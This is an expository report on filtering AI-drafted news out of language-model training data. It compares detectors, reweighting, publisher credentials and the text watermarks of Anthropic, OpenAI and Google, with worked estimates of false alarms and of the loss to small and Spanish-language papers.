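A developer can instead take news only from approved sites. *The Common Pile v0.1* does something similar for copyright reasons. Its team checked the licences of the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text and collected openly licensed news sites separately. They also avoided datasets of model-written text because the law on licensing such text is unsettled. These checks wouldn't reveal a model-drafted article on an approved news site.

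In the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, a list limited to papers with a circulation above 100,000 would cut the share of flagged articles from 9.1% to 1.7%. It would also exclude all smaller papers, even though about 91% of their articles appear to be human-written.

A list of newspapers that rarely use AI could also favour some regions. In the same audit, Pangram flagged 16.5% of articles in Maryland and 13.9% in Alabama, but only 2.9% in New Hampshire and 3.4% in Massachusetts.

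### Dropping sites that are mostly model-written

Checking a sample of pages from each site takes more work but doesn't require anyone to judge the publisher. He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, describe a method that works in four steps:

1. Extract the main text of the site's pages, and discard pages that are short, not in English, not normal prose or mostly repeated elsewhere on the site.
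2. Score 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models.
3. Summarise the 15 scores as nine values, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.
4. Give those values to a simple classifier, trained on websites from 2014 and on copies of such sites in which a model had rewritten the main text from a short description.

The classifier was much more accurate when it used several pages from each site. With one page per site, it missed up to 15.2% of the mostly model-written sites in nine out of ten trials. With 15 pages, it missed at most 1.5% and wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human-written sites.

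This method can remove content farms, but it would keep most model-drafted newspaper articles. The Aldermere newspaper, for example, drafts 9% of its articles with a model, so it would stay in the training data because it is still mostly human-written.

It also works less well on newer models. In September 2026, He and colleagues made 67 sites with the website builder Wix, and the method flagged none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The commercial detector Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a sample of new Wix posts and old human-written pages. But checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

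Most small sites don't have enough text to judge. Of about 1.3 million sites the researchers selected from Common Crawl, only 117,069 had 15 usable English pages. Keeping all the others would let in many content farms, but dropping them would exclude most small sites and every site without English text.

Dropping a whole site can also delete human writing from before the site switched to model-written text. Of the 2,470 mostly model-written sites that turned up in Bing searches, 1,669 had existed before 2023. Some had taken over abandoned addresses. If a local paper closed in 2019 and a content farm took over its address, a developer should remove only the later pages.

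### Scoring each article

A detector can find individual model-drafted articles on a site written mostly by people. At the price He and colleagues paid for Pangram, scoring a million articles would cost about $75,000. Open Pangram, the free version, can process that many in about nine hours.

Suppose a developer has one million recent English-language articles and models drafted 9% of them. That makes 90,000 model-drafted articles and 910,000 human-written ones. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram caught 72% of model-written English texts and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022. At those rates:

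- It correctly removes 90,000 × 0.72 = 64,800 model-drafted articles.
- It wrongly removes 910,000 × 0.045 = 40,950 human-written articles.
- It leaves in 90,000 − 64,800 = 25,200 model-drafted articles.

The model-drafted share of the remaining news falls from 9% to 2.8%, but 39% of the removed articles are human-written.

Pangram 4, a commercial version, would do much better. It caught 96% of the English texts that the open version caught and 64% of those that the open version missed, or about 87% overall. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

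In another hypothetical example, models drafted 31% of 50,000 articles from local Spanish-language papers in the United States, the same share that Pangram flagged among non-English articles in the newspaper audit. The detector's false-alarm rate is assumed to be 1%, the target that the researchers set on test data. If the crawl labels the pages as non-English, Open Pangram catches only 36% of the model-drafted articles.

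Some of these newspapers may have English menus or adverts, so the crawl could label their pages as bilingual. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022 as AI-written. The example assumes that the detector would still catch 72% of the model-drafted articles.

| Articles | Detector | Model-drafted, removed | Human-written, removed | Model-drafted, left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
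| 1,000,000 in English | Open Pangram | 64,800 | 40,950 | 25,200 |
| 1,000,000 in English | Pangram 4 | 78,300 | 90 | 11,700 |
| 50,000 in Spanish, labelled non-English | Open Pangram | 5,600 | 350 | 9,900 |
| 50,000 in Spanish, labelled bilingual | Open Pangram | 11,200 | 9,800 | 4,300 |
| 50,000 in Spanish | Pangram 4 | 11,000 | 35 | 4,500 |

The last row uses a detection rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the highest Pangram has reported for the languages in the newspaper audit.

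With the bilingual label, the Spanish-language papers lose 42% of their articles, including more than a quarter of the human-written ones. These figures are probably too high for news, because the false alarms came from web pages of all kinds and often seemed to result from a site's template. Extracting the article text more cleanly could prevent many of them.

Even a perfect detector would reduce the Spanish-language papers' share of the news, because models draft more of their articles than of other papers'. Spanish articles make up 4.8% of the 1,050,000 articles in the two groups, and would make up 3.7% after perfect filtering.

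A publisher that tunes its own model could make detection harder. *AI "News" Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (2024) reports that one type of detector worked well on text from a tuned news model when the detector used the same underlying model, but poorly when it used a different one.

### Changing an article's weight instead of deleting it

A developer who doesn't trust a detector enough to delete articles can use its score to decide how often a model sees each one. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this approach in three steps:

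1. **Train a detector.** They trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on labelled texts by people and by 27 language models, and adjusted its scores to make them closer to true probabilities. It classified 86% of texts correctly in a harder test with unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model.
2. **Turn the score into a weight.** If *q* is the estimated probability that a model wrote a text, its weight is (1 − *q*)ᵇ divided by the total for all texts. With *b* at 2, a text with a *q* of 0.2 is 64 times as likely to be drawn as one with a *q* of 0.9.
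3. **Resample the data.** They drew texts at random according to these weights, with repeats allowed, until the new set was 1.5 times as large as the original. No text could appear more than ten times.

They tried this on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two small open models, using Wikipedia articles. In each round, a model wrote new endings for passages from the articles, and the next model trained on a mixture of these and the human-written originals. After nine rounds, the models trained on resampled text compared as follows with models trained on the whole mixture, when human and model text were equally common:

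| Model and how it chose words | Perplexity | Variety of phrases within a text | Overlap between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | −4.5% | +3.6% | −3.6% |
| GPT-2, from all tokens | −25.7% | −0.7% | +20.7% |
| SmolLM2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | −2.5% | +6.1% | −4.8% |
| SmolLM2, at a temperature of 0.9 | −1.5% | +11.2% | −7.1% |

Resampling lowered perplexity in every case. Overlap between texts is the measure closest to a narrowing of viewpoints, although it counts only shared phrases. It fell in three cases and rose in one. In that case, the unfiltered model's texts overlapped less partly because they had become incoherent.

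With equal amounts of human and model text, training on the resampled set worked better than training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen model text can be useful. But the resampled set was three times as large as the human text, so extra training could explain some of the improvement.

The researchers further trained existing models, with only 117 million and 360 million parameters, rather than training new ones from scratch. At least half of the text in each mixture was model-written, whereas model-drafted news makes up an estimated 0.12% of an English corpus. The researchers didn't measure viewpoints. If the detector mistook one newspaper's plain style for a model's, the weights could reduce variety, because that newspaper's articles would rarely appear while others appeared up to ten times.

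### Scoring a whole collection

Some of a detector's mistakes on single articles cancel out when a developer scores many articles together. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on three properties of a collection: how varied its words are, how often rare phrases occur, and how much three small language models' predictability scores differ for each text. The score measures how much the collection differs from a sample of human-written text, allowing for normal variation in human text. A developer could use it to choose which outlets' archives to examine more closely.

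The evidence so far is very limited. In one test, the score correlated at 0.93 with the true share of artificial text, but the variety of words alone did better, at 0.97. The researchers wrote the artificial text themselves, using repetitive sentences that made it unusually easy to detect. On clean news articles, which also came from templates, the score raised false alarms 5.6% of the time, close to its 5% target.

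Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing the most suspicious text helps a model learn. They hid eight invented facts in 37 small batches of text, about 70% of them artificial. The model learned nearly all the facts without filtering, so there was little to improve. Removing 75% of the batches also deleted two or three of the facts, and the model recalled fewer facts overall. A developer who removes more news than models drafted will lose reporting in the same way.

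### Signed records from publishers

Publishers could record how they made each article so that developers don't have to guess. The best-known standard for this comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. Its records, called Content Credentials, can list the tools that made or changed a file, including AI tools. The publisher signs each record with a cryptographic key, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the content has changed since.

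The system suits images and video better than text, because people often copy text without the file it came in. The standard can store a record inside plain text as invisible characters, but a corpus developer could delete them during routine cleaning. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh text, removed zero-width characters from every text before scoring it.

A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true, and a missing record doesn't show that a person wrote the article. Newspapers rarely disclose AI use, so a developer who removed only the declared articles would miss nearly all model-drafted news and mainly penalise honest publishers. Accepting only articles with a signed record of human authorship would exclude most news, especially from small papers without the necessary software. A watermark doesn't depend on the publisher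 to declare or sign anything, because the model adds it while writing.

### What developers of open corpora do

Open corpora already include web pages from after ChatGPT's release. The crawls in *Olmo 3*, for example, run from mid-2013 to late 2024, and its early filters don't check whether a model wrote a page.

Ordinary quality filters can't be relied on to exclude model-written text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in a maze of machine-made pages. The researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters, which kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. They also found one such page in FineWeb itself. They recommend checking whether content is correct or where it came from.

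Other developers add model-written text on purpose. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a corpus of 159.6 million synthetic documents on science, technology and mathematics, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes one of machine translations. These developers know which documents came from a model, so they can control how much of each kind to use, which they can't do with news from a crawl.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether developers should filter at all. It projects that with enough computing power, models trained on raw Common Crawl would outperform those trained on the filtered versions it tested. But the text in these experiments dates from before 2023, so it probably includes little AI writing, and the experiments measured performance rather than range of viewpoints.

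### Whether to remove lightly edited reporting

Detectors' results differ most for articles that people and models wrote together. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram flagged 94% of such texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. By choosing a detector, a developer therefore also chooses how much AI help to accept.

Based on the newspaper audit, a filter that removed only fully AI-generated articles would keep about 39,000 mixed articles per million. Some of those would contain a reporter's own interviews and a few sentences that a model had polished.

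To preserve a range of viewpoints, it makes more sense to keep mixed articles, those written partly by a model, than to delete them, though they could perhaps be given less weight. Deleting them also removes the reporter's facts and sources, which may not exist anywhere else. The case for deletion is that even light editing by a model can change an argument, as when Claude Haiku reversed a student's claim about self-driving cars while correcting the grammar. A mixed article's opening and order may also come from the model.

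Machine translations need separate treatment. A Spanish translation of an English report adds no new viewpoint to a corpus that already has the original, but it could be the only account of the event in a Spanish-only corpus.

### Whether filtering protects variety or reduces it

The case for filtering is strongest where models draft much of the coverage. In the earlier calculation with strong sharpening, if models wrote half of the training text, a perfect filter would raise the shopkeepers' frame from 13% of the text back to 20%. If models wrote 9%, the filter would raise the frame's share by only about one percentage point.

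A filter could easily lose more than that by removing articles from small papers. Suppose people wrote 1,000 articles about bus lanes, 800 in large papers and 200 in local ones. Shopkeepers lead 10% of the articles in large papers and 60% in local papers, or 20% overall. If the filter wrongly removes a tenth of the local articles, the shopkeepers' share drops to 19.2%, and most of the benefit is lost. If it removes 28.5% of them, the false-alarm rate for bilingual pages, the share drops to 17.6%, which is worse than not filtering.

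Nobody appears to have measured how many small outlets these filters remove from a real corpus. They seem likely to remove some, because model-written text is most common on the least connected sites and flagged articles are more common in small papers. But a very accurate detector would remove few human-written articles from any outlet, so a developer can prevent much of the harm by paying for a better detector.

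Even with better detection, excluding a model-drafted article loses information when it is the only report of an event. The Tucson site's software drafts stories from recordings of public meetings, and some of those meetings may have no other coverage. Deleting the only story about a meeting would remove both the model's framing and any mention of what people said there.

The same filter can help one viewpoint and hurt another. Suppose a corpus has 60 reports on a subject, 40 of them drafted by models. Removing the 40 would restore the shopkeepers' usual share. But suppose 2% of human-written reports mention a dispute over a traffic survey, and 1% of model-drafted ones do. The chance that no report in the corpus mentions the dispute would then rise from 45% to 67%.

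A developer could avoid some of this by keeping model-drafted articles where there is almost no human reporting, and labeling them as probably model-drafted. Where human reporting is plentiful, they could delete such articles with little risk. Before using any filter, they could also count what it removes by outlet size, region and language, to see whether most of the loss falls on papers like Aldermere's.

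## Excluding model-written text by watermark

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model places in its word choices and that anyone with the right key can detect. It stays with the text when someone copies it, unlike a signed record. Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking their models' text in 2026 because of a new EU law. For now, a developer could use watermarks to remove only a small share of the model-drafted news on the web. Most of that news came from models that didn't mark their text, and each company controls the detector for its own marks.

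### How a key leaves a pattern

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple method, and gave the filtering of future training data as one reason to use it. The method repeats four steps for each token:

1. A program combines a secret key with the previous token to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to split the model's vocabulary at random into a favoured part and the rest.
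3. It raises the model's scores for the favoured tokens by a fixed amount.
4. The model picks the next token at random according to the new scores.

The split changes from token to token. If the next word in the Aldermere story could be "faster" or "quicker", the key may favour "faster" in one sentence and "quicker" in another, so a reader doesn't notice the watermark.

A detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the split for each token, counts how many tokens fall in the favoured part, and calculates:

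*z* = (*g* − *cT*) / √(*Tc*(1 − *c*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of favoured ones, and *c* is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours. A person without the key should use favoured tokens at about the rate *c*, so *z* measures how many standard deviations *g* is above the count expected by chance.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and the key favours a quarter of the vocabulary. A human-written passage would contain about 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 80, *z* is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. About one in 450,000 human-written passages would contain 80 or more by chance.

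Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when *z* is above 4, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 human-written texts. At that threshold, they detected 98.4% of the 200-token passages that a small model wrote as continuations of the openings of news-like web pages.

Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words. After "Barack", for example, the next word is almost certainly "Obama", regardless of the watermark key. News is full of names, numbers and quotations that a model has to copy exactly. According to *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025), post-training makes the problem worse because tuned models have fewer likely words to choose from.

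### How SynthID-Text differs

Google uses a different method, SynthID-Text, which doesn't raise any token's score. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes it as a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number for each candidate, and the higher number wins each match. The detector recalculates these numbers for a finished text and checks whether their average is unusually high.

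In the version that Nemecek and colleagues tested, the tournament doesn't make any word more likely overall, because the model draws every candidate as usual and the numbers favour different words in different places.

A simplified tournament shows why the strength of the mark depends on the model's freedom. Suppose there are only two candidates and the key gives each a 0 or a 1 at random. If the candidates are the same word, the winner's average number is 0.5, as in human-written text. If they differ, it is 0.75. The average for a whole text is therefore:

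0.5 + 0.25 × (the chance that two candidates differ)

When "faster" and "quicker" are equally likely, two candidates differ half the time and the average is 0.625. When the model is 95% sure of one word, they differ 9.5% of the time and the average is 0.524. A text would need about 250 tokens to reach a *z* of 4 if every choice were between two equally likely words, but about 7,000 if the model were 95% sure of every word.

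The chance that two candidate words differ is the same measure of variety that gave 0.32 for the frames in Aldermere's coverage. This chance falls when a model puts more probability on fewer words, which weakens the watermark. The most predictable drafts may therefore be the hardest to detect this way.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected 39% of 200-token prose passages and between 56% and 59% of 400-token ones. Google's own system could do better, since the test used a basic detector, but nobody outside Google can test it.

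In the test, watermarked text was about as predictable as unwatermarked text, and an AI judge rated the two about equally. But a fixed watermark key can make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, because it settles the same choices the same way each time. Developers reduce this effect by varying the random numbers. The test compared only single answers, so it doesn't show whether ten newspapers drafting the same story with one watermarked model would get more similar articles.

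### What Anthropic marks

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text that carries no information about the user. The company applies it worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 watermark their text from the start, and Anthropic has been adding the watermark to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now have it, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not watermark text reliably under all settings.

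A text that Claude has only proofread can also carry the mark. When a reporter asks Claude to correct an article, Claude writes out the whole article again, and the watermark works as it would on a new draft. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, took this to mean that the watermark would mark even a grammar fix. But Anthropic explained the next day that nearly all the words in a proofread text are the writer's own, so the corrections may be too few for a detector to register.

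A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The watermark therefore reflects who chose a story's words, which may not be who chose its facts. A filter would remove a balanced story that Aldermere's reporter wrote and had Claude translate. It would keep a story the reporter wrote alone after asking Claude which points matter, although Claude may have decided to leave out the traffic survey.

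Anthropic's detector is in private preview. The company offers it to groups such as regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. It doesn't list other AI companies that want to clean a training corpus.

### What OpenAI marks

OpenAI followed with a watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act and describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

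OpenAI's watermark has a much narrower scope than Anthropic's. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models through the API can turn the watermark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. A newspaper chain in Ohio that built its drafting tool on the API would therefore publish unmarked text unless it turned the watermark on.

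OpenAI gives its detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case. Its published results show how much the length of a passage matters. Rijo reports the rates for unedited text on psychology, and 정 (2026), in *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다*, a Korean news report, gives the rates after editing:

| Passage | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | About 95% |
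| 400 tokens, unedited, in the editing test | 92% |
| 400 tokens, with 10% of the words changed | 66% |
| 400 tokens, with 25% of the words changed | 17% |

The detection rates for unedited psychology text assume a 1% false-alarm rate. OpenAI found much lower detection rates for mathematics, where a model has less choice of words, but the reports give no figures for news.

In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe a method that sorts the vocabulary into blocks and uses a key to give each block a score. The model then favours the high-scoring blocks, but a budget limits how much of its normal randomness the key can control. The rest stays random, so two newspapers that enter the same prompt can still get different drafts.

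They also prove that textGrain is harder to detect in edited text than two other watermarks. Suppose that, in a long text of *n* tokens, the marked share shrinks in proportion to *n*⁻ᵖ and the uncertainty in each word choice in proportion to *n*⁻ᑫ. A detector can find textGrain when *p* + *q* is below ½, and the other two when 2*p* + *q* is below 1. If *q* is ¼, for example, *p* must be below ¼ for textGrain but only below ⅜ for the others.

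Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a simple watermark that leaves as much randomness in the text as textGrain does. In one case, a detector could find this watermark but not textGrain, so the budget does not cause this weakness.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the company that provides a model to mark the model's text in a machine-readable way, and sometimes requires the organisation that publishes the text to add a label that readers can see.

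The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Another firm, Cobalt, notes that companies don't have to mark text that was in circulation before August.

The law exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar, that doesn't change a text's meaning. The European Commission's guidelines also exempt translations, captions and other short outputs, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains. Anthropic marks translations anyway, which is more than the guidelines require. Another company could leave them unmarked, and a corpus builder would then have no watermark to look for.

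The labelling duty covers AI-generated text on matters of public interest, except text that an editor has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The draft guidelines interpreted this exemption narrowly, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so a site that publishes AI-generated text with hardly any checking may not qualify.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies more detailed steps. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the code in June, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the code lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures for the exemption. Most established European newspapers could probably avoid the label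 this way.

The exemption that lets newspapers publish edited AI-written news without a label matters little for a training corpus, because extraction programs often remove such labels anyway. The machine-readable watermark is more useful to a corpus builder. The exemption doesn't apply to the AI provider, so an article can carry a watermark even when the newspaper doesn't have to label it.

The code also commits its signatories to detection tools that work across systems. Nemecek and colleagues find that each company that watermarks text still uses its own method and keys, and that no shared detector exists yet.

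### How much model-drafted news a developer could exclude

Suppose we have 10,000 model-drafted articles that American newspapers published between December 2022 and November 2026, and that the monthly number rose steadily from zero. Suppose also that OpenAI's models drafted half of the articles, Anthropic's and Google's drafted a fifth each, and other companies' models drafted the rest.

- **OpenAI:** None of the articles carry a mark, because the newspapers are outside the EU and didn't turn on the API option.
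- **Anthropic:** About 16% of its articles date from August 2026 or later. The estimate counts them all as marked, which is generous because some older models gained the watermark only gradually.
- **Google:** The company has marked text from the Gemini app and website since 2024. If it began in the middle of that year, about 84% of its articles are recent enough. The estimate assumes that half of those came from the app or website and that the rest are unmarked.
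- **Others:** None of the articles carry a mark.

If an editor changed about a tenth of the words in each article, and every watermark held up as well as textGrain did in OpenAI's test, a detector would find 66% of the marked articles:

| Company | Model-drafted articles | Marked | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 320 | 211 |
| Google | 2,000 | 840 | 554 |
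| Others | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,160 | 765 |

A developer with access to every detector could therefore exclude about 8% of the model-drafted articles. Google could exclude about 6% with only its own detector, Anthropic could exclude about 2% with only its own, and a developer without access to any detector could exclude none.

Coverage should improve for articles drafted from December 2026 onwards. In the United States, all of Anthropic's articles and half of Google's would carry a mark, or 3,000 out of every 10,000. In the EU, the number could be 6,500 if Google marked all its text there and half of OpenAI's articles came from ChatGPT. The share that a developer could exclude would still depend heavily on editing:

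| Articles | Unedited | 10% of words changed | 25% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, December 2022 to November 2026 | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| American, from December 2026 | 28% | 20% | 5% |
| EU, from December 2026 | 60% | 43% | 11% |

These figures are based on having access to every detector. They could be too high for Anthropic and Google, because the public version of SynthID-Text did worse in tests than textGrain, even on unedited text.

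Because of false alarms, filtering by watermark could remove more human-written articles than model-drafted ones. In the earlier example of a million articles, models drafted 90,000 and people wrote 910,000. If 8% of the model-drafted articles carried a detectable mark, the Anthropic and Google detectors would remove about 6,900 of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate each, they would also remove about 18,000 human-written articles. Pangram 4, which needs no watermark, would remove about 78,300 model-drafted articles and about 90 human-written ones.

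A stricter threshold would solve the false-alarm problem but miss more watermarked articles. With *z* above 4, the two detectors would wrongly remove only about 55 human-written articles. But if scores follow a bell curve, a detector that catches 66% of 400-token watermarked articles at a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 10% of them at that threshold. Longer watermarked articles are easier to detect because *z* grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If the articles were four times as long, the same detector would catch about 93% of them at the same threshold.

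Watermark detection is therefore more useful as a supplement to other detectors than as a replacement. Bahri and Wieting found that combining watermark and non-watermark detectors worked better than using either alone. A developer could, for example, use a strict watermark threshold to catch long articles that a style-based detector had missed.

A company that can use only its own detector could still reduce how much its new models learn directly from its old ones. Anthropic, for example, could remove many Claude-drafted articles from the next Claude's training data. The new model would still learn from articles by other companies' models. If those models favoured a different frame from Claude's, removing only Claude's drafts would change the balance of viewpoints in the remaining news.

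### What an imperfect watermark is worth

*Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) analyses what a developer gains from a watermark that sometimes fails. In the paper's model, a developer repeatedly estimates how common each option is in human writing, for example how common each frame is in coverage of bus lanes. Each new batch mixes human examples with examples drawn from the previous estimate, and the developer keeps all earlier batches. The analysis is "minimax", meaning it looks for the method with the smallest worst-case error.

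They measure the value of a batch by its effective sample size, the number of purely human examples that would be about as informative. If a batch has *n* articles and people wrote a share *h* of them, its effective size is roughly:

- *n* × *h* if the developer can identify every human-written article
- *n* × *h*² if the developer can't tell them apart at all

The square arises because model-written text dilutes changes in human writing. If people wrote only 10% of the articles and their use of a frame rose by 10 percentage points, the frame's share of all articles would rise by only one point. Random variation can easily hide a change that small.

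A watermark multiplies the second figure by a factor that depends on the detector. When the detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, the factor is:

*u*²/*v* + (1 − *u*)²/(1 − *v*)

Here *u* is the share of human-written articles that the detector passes as unmarked, and *v* is the share of all articles that it passes. The next table applies this to batches of 1,000 articles. The two middle columns use a 1% false-alarm rate, with the detection rates from the coverage estimate:

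| Share written by people | No watermark | 8% of model drafts caught | 66% caught | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 828 | 830 | 873 | 910 |
| 50% | 250 | 257 | 369 | 500 |
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 24 | 100 |

When people write 91% of the news, a perfect watermark adds only about a tenth to the effective sample. When people write 10%, a perfect watermark makes the effective sample ten times as large, but one that misses a third of model drafts leaves it at only 24. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that as the human share shrinks towards zero, a watermark can't help much unless its miss rate shrinks too, so watermarks would need to work best on the subjects where models write nearly everything.

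The formulas hold only up to constant factors and under certain conditions, so the numbers are best used to compare the columns. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows the human share and the previous model's estimate, and that the model doesn't sharpen. It describes how well a developer can learn the true mix of frames, but not how many of them a finished model will use.

### The trace that marked text leaves in a model

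A filter will always miss some watermarked articles, and a model trained on them can pick up a faint version of the watermark. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this effect "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Earlier researchers coined the term for altered images that leave a detectable trace in any classifier trained on them.

In one study, researchers had a model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then used them to further train Llama-7B, an older open model from Meta. They varied the share of pairs that carried a watermark of the kind Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed. Even when only 5% carried it, the researchers could detect the watermark's influence on the finished model, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm.

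The ordinary detector was too weak because the trace hardly shows in the new model's own writing. Sander and colleagues instead gave the model marked text and checked which token it predicted at each point. A model trained on marked text is slightly more likely to predict the favoured token after the same few words. The researchers scored up to millions of tokens and counted each repeated sequence only once, since repetition could make a chance pattern look significant.

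The watermarked training data had no clear effect on the model's average score across four benchmarks, which was 15.8 with no watermarked text and 15.9 with 5%. One model can therefore pick up another's word preferences without a change in the usual measures of quality, although a preference for certain tokens is not a viewpoint.

The test would be harder to use on an ordinary news corpus. Sander and colleagues put the marked text into a small final stage of training, where it had more influence than it would in pretraining. Their 5% share of marked text is about 40 times the estimated share of model-drafted news in an English corpus. Their most sensitive test also needs the watermark's key and access to the model's predictions, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders.

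A watermark could still help researchers run the missing experiment on pretraining with and without model-drafted news. If they watermarked the model drafts with their own key, they could measure how strongly each trained model had absorbed those drafts. They could then check whether the models with the strongest trace of the watermark also used the fewest frames.
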